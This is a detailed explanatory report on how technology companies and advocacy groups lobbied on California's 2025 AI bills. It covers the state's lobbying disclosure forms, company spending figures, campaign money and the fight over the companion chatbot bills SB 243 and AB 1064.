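# Tech industry lobbying on California's AI bills in 2025

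## Which AI bills were at stake, and how does California disclose lobbying?

California's Political Reform Act, which voters adopted in 1974, requires anyone who spends above certain thresholds on lobbying to report that spending to the state. These reports drew unusual attention in 2025, when technology companies, their trade associations and advocacy groups lobbied on four AI bills, and Meta reported more state lobbying than in any previous year.

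Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* that California is home to much of the industry and that people on several sides hoped its laws would become a model for the country. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, the most sweeping AI safety bill the state had produced, so his signature on the 2025 bills was not assured.

### The four bills and their calendar

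Bills labeled "SB" began in the state Senate, and those labeled "AB" began in the Assembly. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* (2025) describes all four bills.

- SB 53, by Senator Scott Wiener, deals with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which the bill defines by the computing power that went into training them. Large developers must publish the protocols they use against catastrophic harms, and the bill sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers.
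- SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, deals with companion chatbots, AI systems built to hold human-like, continuing social conversations with a user. Operators must disclose that the bot is artificial and have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm.
- AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 if the chatbot was foreseeably capable of certain behaviors, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit exchanges.
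- AB 1018, also by Bauer-Kahan, would impose transparency duties on those who build or use automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or shapes decisions about people in areas such as hiring, housing and health care.

Newsom signed the two Senate bills and vetoed AB 1064. AB 1018 stalled on the Senate floor.

The Legislature works in two-year sessions, and the session that handled these bills opened in December 2024. AB 1018 became a "two-year bill", the Sacramento term for a bill that does not pass in the first year but can come back in the second. The 2025 sitting ended in mid-September, after the last scheduled day of floor votes on Friday, September 12.

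Newsom then had until October 13 to sign or veto the bills. The state constitution gives the governor 30 days from adjournment, and the Legislature adjourned a day late, on Saturday, September 13. Lima-Strong gave the deadline as October 12, which is 30 days after the scheduled close.

### Who has to file

Two state offices run the disclosure system. The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) interprets and enforces the Political Reform Act. The Secretary of State receives the filings and publishes them in Cal-Access, a public database of lobbying and campaign finance reports.

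The FPPC's *Lobbying Manual* (2019) defines direct communication as talking to, writing to or testifying before a legislator, a legislative aide, an elected state officer or certain agency officials in order to influence a bill or regulation. Lobbying the governor to sign or veto a bill also counts. Employees become lobbyists if they spend at least a third of their paid time in a calendar month on direct communication, and contractors do if they earn $2,000 or more for it in a month from all clients combined.

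A lobbying firm is a business that lobbies officials for paying clients. A lobbyist employer is a company or group that has a lobbyist on staff or hires a lobbying firm. Lobbying firms, and employers with lobbyists on staff, must register with the Secretary of State within 10 days, according to Legalfina's *Section § 86100*, a copy of the statute with explanations. A company that only hires an outside firm does not register, but it signs a form authorizing the firm to act for it and files the same quarterly report as other lobbyist employers.

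A company that has no lobbyist or lobbying firm must still report for any quarter in which it spends $5,000 or more to influence state action, for example on newspaper advertisements urging readers to call the governor. The FPPC calls such a company a "$5,000 filer".

The California Secretary of State's *Lobbying Disclosure* page matches each kind of filer to its forms. These matter most here:

| Form | Who files it | Main contents |
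| --- | --- | --- |
| 615 | Individual lobbyist | Meals and gifts for officials; campaign contributions made or delivered |
| 625 | Lobbying firm | Each client, the bills lobbied for that client, and what the client paid |
| 635 | Lobbyist employer or coalition | Bills lobbied; pay of in-house lobbyists; payments to lobbying firms; meals and gifts; other payments |
| 640 | Attachment to 635 or 645 | Overhead, advertising, consultants, research, pay of other staff |
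| 645 | $5,000 filer | Bills lobbied; meals and gifts; other payments |
| 690 | Anyone correcting an earlier report | The corrected entries |

Each report covers a calendar quarter and is due at the end of the following month (April 30, July 31, October 31 or January 31), or on the next business day if that date falls on a weekend or holiday. Late filers owe $10 a day, according to the instructions on Form 635, the FPPC's *Report of Lobbyist Employer or Report of Lobbying Coalition* (2016).

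### Inside an employer's report

The FPPC's manual includes a filled-in set of forms for a fictional California Care Providers' Association. In one quarter, the association spends $62,021.04 on its in-house lobbyists, $9,000 on a lobbying firm, $12,616.80 on "activity expenses" and $32,919.12 on other payments to influence, for a total of $116,556.96. Activity expenses are payments that benefit officials or their families. Here they are mostly the $10,225.50 in salary and expenses paid to an official's spouse, along with some meals and a reception. A news report of what a company "spent" on lobbying in a quarter refers to this kind of total.

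A lobbyist's reported pay includes gross wages and benefits given in place of wages, such as stock options, but not payroll taxes or the employer's health plan contributions. If a lobbyist has other duties, the employer reports only the share of pay that is for lobbying. The employer calculates that share itself and keeps a written description of its method in its own files.

"Other payments" is the least specific category. It covers office overhead, consultants, polling, campaigns that urge the public to contact officials, and the pay of staff who are not lobbyists but spend at least 10 percent of their time in a month on lobbying work. The FPPC's *Lobbying* (2016), a fact sheet on this category, tells private filers to itemize any payee who receives $2,500 or more in a quarter and to attach a code for the main purpose. A filer that pays one vendor large sums for two purposes may split them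 between two codes or report the total under the code for the larger purpose. In one of the fact sheet's examples, a $100,000 contract for commercials that includes $10,000 of strategic advice is reported entirely as advertising.

The form lists campaign contributions separately and excludes them from the grand total, so a company's lobbying figure does not include what it gave to candidates.

The form also has a cumulative column, which counts from January 1 of the first year of the two-year session. In a report for the last quarter of 2025, that column gives the year's total. In a 2026 report, it combines both years, and a reader can mistake the figure for a single year's total.

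### What a filing does not show

An employer lists all the bills it lobbied on in a single box. The fictional association lists five bills and one regulation there, and the form doesn't divide the $116,556.96 among them. Lobbying firms list bills separately for each client, with one sum per client. The money can be tied to a bill only when the filer lists nothing else, as in the manual's example of an imaginary XYZ Company that reports $14,506.04 and one Assembly bill. A large technology company that lobbies on privacy, taxes and AI in the same quarter reports one total for all three, so its filing doesn't show how much it spent on SB 53 or AB 1064.

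The form also has no space for the filer's position. The rules count promoting, modifying, opposing and delaying a bill as influencing it, and all of these produce the same entry. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed AB 1064, while the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media supported it. Lima-Strong found that the state's disclosures listed both as having lobbied on the bill. To learn which side each took, a reader has to check letters to lawmakers or public statements.

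A filer may list a bill only if it "actively lobbied" on it, meaning it contacted officials about the bill or directed someone to do so. Tracking a bill is not enough. However, a filer may describe a bill in words instead of giving its number, so a search for "AB 1018" can miss a filing.

Much contact with officials goes largely unreported. The employer's report lists officials who received a meal, gift or contribution, but not meetings or calls. An executive who occasionally phones legislators becomes a lobbyist only if the calls take up a third of a month's paid time. An employee who joins the company's registered lobbyist at a meeting as a subject expert is not engaged in direct communication under the FPPC's definition. The state reports also exclude federal lobbying and litigation. In one of the manual's examples, a client pays a firm $50,000, of which $15,000 goes to lobbying the state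 Legislature, and the firm reports only that $15,000.

Very small filers can be hard to find because, under the FPPC's rules, an employer that has never spent $2,500 in any one reportable category in a quarter files only on paper.

### How the same money can count twice

Adding reports together can also count the same money more than once, because several filers may report one payment. In a hypothetical example, a company that already files as a lobbyist employer pays $100 to its trade association in response to a special appeal for lobbying money, and the association spends it on its lobbyist's salary. The company reports $100 under "other payments", and the association reports $100 under lobbyist pay. The two reports total $200, although only $100 of lobbying took place. If the association spends the money on a lobbying firm instead, the firm also reports the $100, so it is counted three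 times.

This happens only when the payment is meant for lobbying. The FPPC does not treat a private company's regular dues to a genuine trade association as a payment to influence legislation, even if the association spends part of them on a lobbyist. If the $100 in the example were dues, the company would report nothing and the association would report $100. The combined total would be right, but the company's own figure would be too low because it would leave out lobbying the company had helped pay for.

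For technology companies that belong to several associations, this second effect may well matter more than double counting. The lobbying reports give no way to measure it because they do not show how much of an association's lobbying each member's dues paid for.

Lobbying coalitions disclose more. The FPPC defines a coalition as a group of ten or more, formed mainly to influence state action, whose members share the cost of a lobbyist. It must name every member and report what each one paid. Members that file their own reports also list these payments, so adding the coalition's total to its members' totals counts that money twice.

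The most common mistake is counting the same fee twice. Every fee an employer pays to a lobbying firm should appear in both of their reports. The fictional association's $9,000, for example, is on its own Form 635 and on the firm's Form 625. A total should therefore use either the employers' reports or the firms' reports.

### Totals from lobbying firms, and why they move

Each quarter, *Capitol Weekly*, a news outlet that covers state government, adds up the payments that registered lobbying firms disclose on Form 625. Its article *Q4 2025 spending on lobbying firms exceeded $91 million* (2026) reported a total of more than $351 million for 2025. That figure covers every industry and every subject before the state government, and nobody can separate out the AI share.

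Counting only what lobbying firms receive avoids counting the same payment twice, once from the client's report and once from the firm's, but it omits in-house lobbyists, as the outlet points out. For the imaginary care providers, this method would count only $9,000 of $116,556.96, less than 8 percent. Two companies with equal lobbying budgets can have very different totals if one relies on its own staff and the other hires firms.

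The totals also change after publication. Filers correct their reports on Form 690, and the FPPC sets no fixed deadline, asking only that they do so as soon as practicable. Capitol Weekly therefore prints the date it collected its data. It collected the data for the 2025 total on February 3, 2026, one day after the fourth-quarter reports were due, because the usual January 31 deadline fell on a Saturday. In the same article, it updated its third-quarter figure to more than $92 million to account for amendments. Capitol Weekly also warns that copying numbers from Cal-Access is imperfect and that badly formatted entries can slip through.

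### The filings and the governor's deadline

Clients of lobbying firms spent more in that third quarter, July through September, than in any other quarter of 2025, though not by a wide margin. The quarterly average was about $88 million. The final amendments and floor votes on the AI bills also took place in the third quarter. Reports for it were due on October 31, 18 days after Newsom's deadline.

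Filers may report before the deadline but don't have to, and they can't report on a full quarter until it ends. When Lima-Strong wrote about the chatbot bills on September 23, with two of them on Newsom's desk, the latest available spending figures went only through the end of June. Lobbying of the governor's office between October 1 and October 13 fell in the fourth quarter, for which reports were not due until February 2, 2026.

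Lobbying registrations become public sooner than payments do. A lobbying firm must add a new client to its registration before it starts work for that client. Bauer-Kahan told Lima-Strong that an opponent had brought in new lobbyists at the last minute to fight her. If they came from an outside firm, the public could have learned of the hiring, but not the fee, while the bill was still pending.

### Changes since 2025

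The reporting rules have barely changed. The FPPC's *Fourth Quarter Update 2025* (2025) listed no new legislation, advice letters or commission opinions on lobbying. AB 2592, a 2026 bill, proposed making the FPPC responsible for lobbyists' ethics training from 2029, which would not affect what lobbyists disclose. AB 808, a 2025 law that amends the Political Reform Act, will take effect only when the Secretary of State certifies a replacement for Cal-Access, according to the FPPC (2026).

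The replacement for Cal-Access is years late. Lathan (2026) reported on December 4, in *California's outdated campaign website still isn't fixed after 10 years*, that Cal-Access has had no significant makeover since the early 2000s and that many filers pay law firms to deal with it. Governor Jerry Brown signed the law ordering a new system in 2016, and the public launch was expected in 2019. The projected cost has reached $92 million. In 2026 the Secretary of State's office asked lawmakers for another $11.8 million and promised to finish by the end of the year. Shortly before the November 16 launch date, it postponed the system again, to February 16, 2027, and blamed unfinished software.

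The California Secretary of State's *CAL-ACCESS Replacement System (CARS) Go-Live Updates* page, which still gives the November date, describes a plain-language search that is meant to replace today's form-by-form browsing. The office plans to transfer the old filings to the new system, so the 2025 reports should remain available after the current site closes.

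## Who spent the most, and was it a record?

Among the technology companies with published totals for 2025, Meta spent the most on lobbying California officials. In March 2026, the nonprofit news outlet CalMatters (2026) reported that Meta had spent at least $4.6 million and Google more than $3.5 million. The other totals in the table below come from the same analysis, except Amazon's, which comes from an August CalMatters (2026) article on data center lobbying.

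| Filer | State lobbying, all of 2025 | A record for this filer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | At least $4.6 million | Yes |
| Google | More than $3.5 million | No, 2024 was far higher |
| Amazon | More than $1.7 million | Unknown |
| Andreessen Horowitz (venture capital) | $300,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic (maker of Claude) | More than $200,000 | First year it reported any |
| Coinbase (cryptocurrency exchange) | $200,000 | Yes |
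| TechEquity (nonprofit that favors AI regulation) | Nearly $200,000 | Unknown |
| OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) | More than $155,000 | Yes, but only its second year |

Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) reports that a February 2026 check of the filings found nearly $5 million in spending by Meta and more than $3 million by Google. The small differences between the sources' figures don't change the ranking. CalMatters describes TechEquity's figure as spending on "state issue advocacy", so it may cover more than the others.

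None of these totals covers only AI bills. Google, for example, described its 2025 lobbying as related to "technology budget funding and generative artificial intelligence".

Neither CalMatters nor the Daily Journal gives a 2025 state total for Microsoft or Apple. Industry groups also represent both companies in Sacramento. Apple, for example, helps fund the Chamber of Progress, along with Google and Amazon.

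*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) gives much larger 2025 figures for Meta ($26.29 million) and Amazon ($17.89 million), but those are for federal lobbying.

For the trade associations and most of the advocacy groups, the published figures stop at the end of June. Lima-Strong took these from the state filings:

| Filer | State lobbying, January to June 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| TechNet | Nearly $200,000 |
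| Chamber of Progress | Nearly $200,000 |
| Common Sense Media | More than $94,000 |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | $60,000 |
| American Innovators Network | $40,000 |
| Tech Oversight California | $1,500 |

The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups, is led by Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator. Tech Oversight California and Common Sense Media both campaign for children's online safety. In those six months, the four industry groups together spent about five times as much as the two advocacy groups. Doubling the figures would not fairly estimate spending for the full year, because lobbying usually peaks in the third quarter.

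### Was 2025 a record?

Meta's 2025 spending was a record for the company, which has lobbied in Sacramento since 2010. CalMatters found that Meta spent more in 2025 than in the previous five years combined, which means it averaged less than $920,000 a year over those five years.

Google's record year was 2024. It spent $10.7 million from July through September 2024, about three times what it spent in all of 2025. CalMatters (2024) called this the largest quarterly lobbying total that any organization had reported in a decade. According to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024), Google spent $6.2 million from 2005 through 2023 and never passed $1.3 million in a quarter. It averaged about $261,000 a quarter in the first half of 2024.

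Google paid nearly all of the $10.7 million to two other organizations, with $7 million going to CCIA and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association. The two groups bought television and social media ads against two bills on journalism funding. One, AB 886, would have made large platforms pay news outlets for using their work. Both bills died after Google agreed to put $55 million over five years into a fund for local newsrooms.

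Google was also fighting SB 1047 that summer, but Wiener, who wrote that bill too, told LAist that Google's lobbying at the Capitol seemed more focused on journalism funding. He said of the lobbying on SB 1047, "It was not a tidal wave of activity." So Google spent far more in 2024 than in 2025, but not necessarily more on AI.

Google's 2025 total was still more than ten times its annual average from 2005 through 2023, and it was probably the company's second highest.

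The records set by smaller filers mean less. OpenAI had only one earlier year to beat, because it began lobbying the state in 2024 and spent nearly $140,000 that year. Andreessen Horowitz and Coinbase both set records with sums that were tiny compared with what Google reported in 2024. Amazon spent more than $918,000 in the third quarter of 2024, its largest quarter up to then, but the same reporting does not include its earlier annual totals.

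The industry as a whole almost certainly didn't set a record in 2025. The seven companies in the first table together reported just under $10.7 million for the full year, about as much as Google alone reported for one quarter of 2024. Adding the other published 2024 figures for these companies (Google's first half, Amazon's and Meta's third quarters, and OpenAI's full year) brings the 2024 total to about $12.6 million, even though most of the year is missing for Amazon and Meta.

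Google's two payments to associations account for $9.75 million of that. Without them, spending may well have been higher in 2025 than in 2024, though the 2024 figures are too incomplete to be sure.

Two industry totals that are sometimes compared, $22.5 million for 2024 and $2.5 million for the first half of 2025, can't show that spending fell. *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills* (Wu 2025), a Bloomberg Government newsletter, gives the 2025 figure as a minimum. The 2024 figure has no traceable source, and it is unclear which companies it includes or whether it counts Google's $7 million a second time through CCIA's report. Even if both figures are right, the 2025 figure covers only the first six months, the quieter half of the year.

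Lobbying spending by all interests also reached a record in 2024. CalMatters (2025) counted roughly $540 million, up from $485 million in 2023, but acknowledged that its method counts some payments twice, including the $7 million that Google gave CCIA. Bloomberg Government's *Energy, Tech Led Lobbying Spending of $545 Million in California* (2025) gives a slightly higher total and ranks energy first, ahead of technology and health care. The $351 million that Capitol Weekly reported for 2025 covers only payments to lobbying firms, so it isn't comparable to the 2024 totals.

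### Meta's year, quarter by quarter

Meta's annual total is fairly certain, but the published figures for parts of the year contradict each other. In September 2025, while the AI bills were awaiting Newsom's decision, Wolffe (2025) reported in the Sacramento Bee article *Calif. Gov. Gavin Newsom faces tidal wave of tech money* that Meta had spent $219,800 in the first six months of the year. That is slightly more than TechNet spent in the same period, and less than the nearly $366,000 Meta spent in the third quarter of 2024.

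Secondhand reports, apparently based on Bloomberg Government data, give higher figures of $518,605 for the second quarter alone and $1,036,728 for the first three quarters. The second-quarter figure is more than the $219,800 total for the entire first half of the year, so at least one of these figures is wrong, outdated or mislabeled.

The two figures may differ because Meta amended a report after one of them came out, or because someone copied a number from the form's cumulative column. In the second case, $518,605 could be the half-year total and $219,800 the total for one quarter. No published source confirms either explanation.

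According to the secondhand account, Meta paid about $3.1 million to the California Chamber of Commerce, a business association that opposed AB 1064. If the $4.6 million includes this payment, Meta spent about $1.5 million on everything else, and its record year resembles Google's in 2024, when most of the money also went through an association. The Chamber lobbies on many subjects, and the account doesn't explain what the payment was for.

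Meta appears to have made the $3.1 million Chamber payment in the fourth quarter, though this is an inference from uncertain figures. If Meta had spent only $1,036,728 by the end of September, it must have spent around $3.6 million between October and December. Subtracting the Chamber payment leaves about $500,000, close to the figure given for the second quarter.

By either set of numbers, Meta spent more than three-quarters of its 2025 total in the second half of the year. The Daily Journal also found that spending by both Meta and Google rose sharply then, and that both companies listed AB 1064 among the bills they lobbied on. It examined the filings after Bauer-Kahan again complained about late hiring to oppose that bill.

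It is unclear how much Meta spent before the bills were decided. Money spent in the third quarter could have influenced the votes, but most of the fourth quarter came after Newsom had acted. Wolffe's $219,800 is the only sum that a named report clearly places before the deadline. The secondhand figures would raise it to about $1 million by the end of September. Meta's reports for the third and fourth quarters, which are public in Cal-Access, would show how the rest divides between the two quarters, but they would not separate the first 13 days of October from the rest of the year.

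### What the $39 million includes

The most widely repeated figure for 2025 is larger than any of these. CalMatters calculated that major AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million on influencing California politics that year. The figure combines lobbying, campaign money and behested payments, which a company makes to a charity or other body at an elected official's request.

Lobbying is the smaller part of the total. The sums the analysis lists for Meta, Google, Andreessen Horowitz, Coinbase, Anthropic and OpenAI add up to about $9 million, less than a quarter of the total.

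Most of the rest is election money from Meta. In July 2025 the company transferred $20 million to its own new committee to support state candidates who favor fewer AI regulations. Meta and Google each gave $5 million to California Leads, a committee whose only other funder was the venture capital firm SV Angel. Meta gave $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 sitting legislators from both parties. In total, Meta gave more than $25 million to 44 committees.

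Much of this money was still unspent at the end of 2025, when California Leads held more than $9.5 million. The $39 million is what companies paid in, so adding it to the committees' 2026 election spending would count some of the money twice.

Committees like Meta's, often called super PACs, may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. In September 2025 Meta started another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for state races nationwide. Wolffe reported that this group and two other technology super PACs had $200 million between them. None of that is lobbying money, and only part was meant for California.

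Companies also made behested payments, which were smaller but requested by officials who were deciding on the bills. Meta made 34 in 2025, totaling $1,245,000, at the request of Newsom and legislators from both parties. Google made one payment of $10,000 in June 2025 at the request of Wiener, whose SB 53 was then before the Legislature. Coinbase made its first behested payments, totaling $95,000, at the request of five legislators.

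CalMatters puts Meta's total at nearly $30 million. Meta's lobbying and campaign contributions alone come to about $29.6 million, so the total seems to exclude the behested payments.

Lobbying spending and campaign contributions are easy to confuse. In a newsletter summarizing its own analysis, CalMatters (2026) counted $60,000 for the California Democratic Party as part of Coinbase's $200,000 in lobbying. The full article lists the party gift separately, as a campaign contribution.

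### Oil and gas spent far more on lobbying

CalMatters placed technology alongside oil and gas at the top of the state's political spenders. The two industries' totals are almost equal. Fossil fuel companies spent nearly $34 million on lobbying in 2025, by Politico's count, and another $5.3 million on campaign contributions.

The two industries used their money very differently. Oil and gas companies put about 86 percent of theirs into lobbying. They spent nearly four times as much on lobbying as the six technology and cryptocurrency companies whose lobbying CalMatters itemized. Adding Amazon would narrow the gap only a little.

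Meta also spent far less than Chevron, the largest single company spender. *Big Oil spent over $26 million to lobby California officials* (Chico News & Review, 2025) reports that Chevron spent $10.9 million in the first nine months of 2025, more than twice Meta's total for the full year. The Western States Petroleum Association, the oil industry's main trade group in the state, spent nearly $8.9 million in the same nine months.

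Oil companies also pay for advertising through separate groups. Chevron outspent every other company in the second quarter of 2025, and most of its nearly $3.9 million went to Californians for Energy Independence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chevron Tops California Lobbying as Oil Industry Hits Regulation* (2025). The group was running an advertising campaign on state energy policy.

The oil and gas industry did not set a spending record in 2025 either. Communities for a Better Environment (2025), which campaigns against oil and gas, put the industry's 2024 spending at $38 million.

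### How critics and companies explain the money

Critics quoted by CalMatters see the spending as a way to buy access and to frighten legislators. Sean McMorris of Common Cause California, which works on government transparency, said that companies were spending now because AI regulation in the state is still new. He granted that they don't always win, but argued that even those that lose are "to some degree, buying influence".

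Catherine Bracy, who founded TechEquity, said legislators "see that war chest" in a company's election committee and worry that the company might use it against them in a future race. If she is right, a committee can affect votes without spending anything, and the unspent millions in California Leads may have influenced votes on the 2025 bills. Her claim is hard to test, since a legislator who changed a vote out of fear would have little reason to admit it.

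Meta replied that its election spending helps candidates of any party who "support and defend the American tech industry". Izzy Gardon, a spokesperson for Newsom, said the behested payments were public contributions to independent charities and "do not influence the governor or any state decision-making". Neither reply addressed the $4.6 million in lobbying. Wiener's office did not respond to CalMatters.

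Jim Ross, a consultant who has worked on more than 100 California campaigns, agreed that $39 million is a lot of money but said that "in statewide politics it's not a huge amount". He thinks companies spend more when the government is considering rules that affect them and they want a particular result. The timing of Meta's increase and Google's 2024 campaign fits that view. High spending may therefore only reflect a company's expectation of costly legislation, whether or not the money changes the outcome.

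### Technology money in the 2026 elections

Technology companies and investors then spent heavily in the 2026 legislative elections. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) found that technology interests had supplied at least 20 percent of contributions to outside groups in those races. *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million, much of it to help moderate Democrats against more progressive, union-backed opponents. California Leads accounted for $17 million. Grow California, funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent another $24 million. At least nine Democrats with business backing won seats.

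## Who fought over the chatbot bills SB 243 and AB 1064, and what happened to them?

Technology trade groups opposed both chatbot bills for most of 2025, while several children's advocacy groups supported both. Amendments to SB 243 in early September split the groups on each side. Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on October 13.

### What each bill required

SB 243 covers users of every age. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the text that Newsom signed, requires operators to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Operators must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line.

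When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is talking to an AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees.

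AB 1064 dealt only with minors, and its central rule was stricter. Operators could not have offered a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviors. Legislative staff listed six in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025):

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
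- offering therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or do something illegal
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
- optimizing for engagement at the expense of the other safeguards

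The bills also differed on when operators must treat a user as a minor. SB 243's extra protections apply when the operator knows a user is a minor. AB 1064 would have used the same test at first, but from January 1, 2027, operators would have had to treat every user as a child unless they reasonably determined otherwise.

AB 1064 was originally much broader. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), the first version would also have banned social scoring systems and some facial recognition for children, and required developers to classify their systems by potential harm to kids. Bauer-Kahan dropped those parts in the Senate. Supporters attributed the narrowing to the state's budget problems, and legislative staff wrote that it removed provisions that had drawn opposition.

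### How the September amendments changed the sides

Padilla's bill changed most on September 4, a week before its final vote. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) describes the main cuts. The amendments replaced outside audits with self-reporting, limited the three-hour reminders to known minors instead of everyone, and exempted certain video game bots and smart speakers.

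The Tech Oversight Project, the parent of Tech Oversight California, withdrew its support within days. In its letter to Padilla, it also objected that operators can easily ignore a rule that depends on "actual knowledge" of a user's age, and that the reporting duty would not begin until July 2027. Lima-Strong learned from letters circulating in the Legislature that Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics had withdrawn too. The pediatricians feared that the weakened bill could "mislead parents and users into believing they are safeguarded when they are not". Mothers Against Media Addiction also dropped its support, blaming "dirty tricks" by tech groups.

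Some advocates kept supporting SB 243 after others withdrew. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide after forming a relationship with a chatbot, testified for the bill at several hearings and praised it when Newsom signed it. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, also continued to support it.

Two industry groups, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, came to favor SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable". TechNet acknowledged that SB 243 set clearer rules than AB 1064 but still had "concerns with its approach". The American Innovators Network asked Newsom to veto both bills and warned that SB 243 would invite speculative lawsuits that small companies could not easily afford.

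The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) reproduces a 2026 letter in which TechNet wrote that lawmakers had removed the audits "following industry engagement" about their cost and the risk of exposing proprietary information. TechNet, as a trade association, has some reason to exaggerate its influence, but Tech Oversight also blamed industry for the changes. Two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that Padilla's team had also consulted Governor Newsom's staff on the amendments.

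Padilla defended the result as the most he could get enacted. He told Lima-Strong he would prefer the strongest possible protections, but that users would get none unless the Legislature passed a bill and the governor signed it. He wanted "something that can be in place this January". He and Bauer-Kahan supported each other's bills and hoped Newsom would sign both.

### The arguments over AB 1064

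Opponents mainly objected that AB 1064 was too broad. The bill defined a companion chatbot as one that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted "emotion-based" questions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025), a September 19 letter to Newsom from five business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, argued that nearly all chatbots remember users and keep up such dialogue. The groups thought that even asking whether a user needs anything might count as an unprompted emotion-based question.

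The bill's supporters wanted it to reach some general-purpose chatbots. Legislative staff wrote that the definition included the version of ChatGPT that, according to a lawsuit, had encouraged 16-year-old Adam Raine of California to take his own life. Both sides therefore agreed that the bill could cover products like ChatGPT, but they disagreed about whether a company could make such a product safe enough to offer to minors.

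The industry coalition argued that no company could comply with AB 1064. Its best example was a child who asks for tips on healthy eating. The answer would help most children, but a child with an eating disorder might take it as encouragement, and the operator would be liable even if the child had never mentioned the disorder. The coalition also asked what a chatbot should do when a seven-year-old asks whether Santa is real, since a kind answer might put the child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy. Because families could sue over such cases, opponents expected companies to bar minors altogether.

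SB 243's definition is also broad. It covers any system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", and TechNet complained that it too includes general-purpose models. So breadth alone can't explain why CCIA and the Chamber of Progress preferred Padilla's bill. They probably cared more about what each bill would do to the companies it covered. SB 243 requires those companies to add notices and a protocol, while AB 1064 might have made them lose their users under 18.

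Opponents also raised constitutional objections. CCIA compared the bill to California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2011. NetChoice's *One Big Beautiful Veto Request Letter* (2025) challenged what it described as a requirement that chatbots "prioritize factual accuracy". The final bill was narrower, barring chatbots only from putting validation ahead of accuracy or safety. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. In May 2025, a Florida judge rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defense in Garcia's lawsuit, which later settled.

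CCIA's letter also estimated that the bill would cost the state $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year in tax revenue by the end of the decade. That worst case assumes that California misses most of the economic gains from AI, an unlikely result of a bill about minors' access to chatbots. In a milder scenario, where 2,000 AI jobs leave the state, the estimated loss was about $44 million a year.

Supporters argued that the harms came from design choices, so companies should have to fix the design before offering the product to children. Bauer-Kahan said the aim was chatbots that are "safe by design". Common Sense Media and its allies wrote to lawmakers that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions by May 2025 and about a third of users reported negative experiences. In Common Sense Media's own tests, Meta AI, Character.AI and other bots easily produced harmful sexual content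 and dangerous advice. The letter also cited the Raine and Setzer lawsuits, whose allegations no court had ruled on.

Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025) reported on September 22 that nearly 70 organizations wanted Newsom to sign the bill, more than double the number two weeks earlier. Attorney General Rob Bonta also backed it.

Individual companies said less in public than their associations did. A Meta spokesperson would not tell Wolffe whether the company opposed any particular bill on Newsom's desk. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed AB 1064, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

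### What the advertisements said

Lima-Strong searched Meta's library of political ads and found that the American Innovators Network had spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 ads about California politics. That is more than it reported spending on lobbying in the first half of the year. Over two dozen of the ads attacked AB 1064, which the group said would "hurt classrooms" and block "the tools students and teachers ...". Dozens more targeted another of Bauer-Kahan's AI bills. Others warned of AI "red tape" and urged lawmakers to "stand with Little Tech".

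TechNet spent about $10,000 on more than a dozen ads against AB 1064, warning that the bill would "slam the brakes" on innovation and leave teachers unable to prepare students for the future. Kovacevich made a similar case in a *Times of San Diego* op-ed that circulated in the Capitol before the final votes. He wrote of the bill's description of AI companions, "You'd be hard-pressed to find an AI tool that doesn't fit that definition."

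These sums cover only Facebook and Instagram, and they are small compared with the companies' lobbying totals. The ads focused on schools, although AB 1064 did not name classroom software as a target. Opponents argued that the bill's definition was so broad that it would also cover AI tutors.

### Votes, signature and veto

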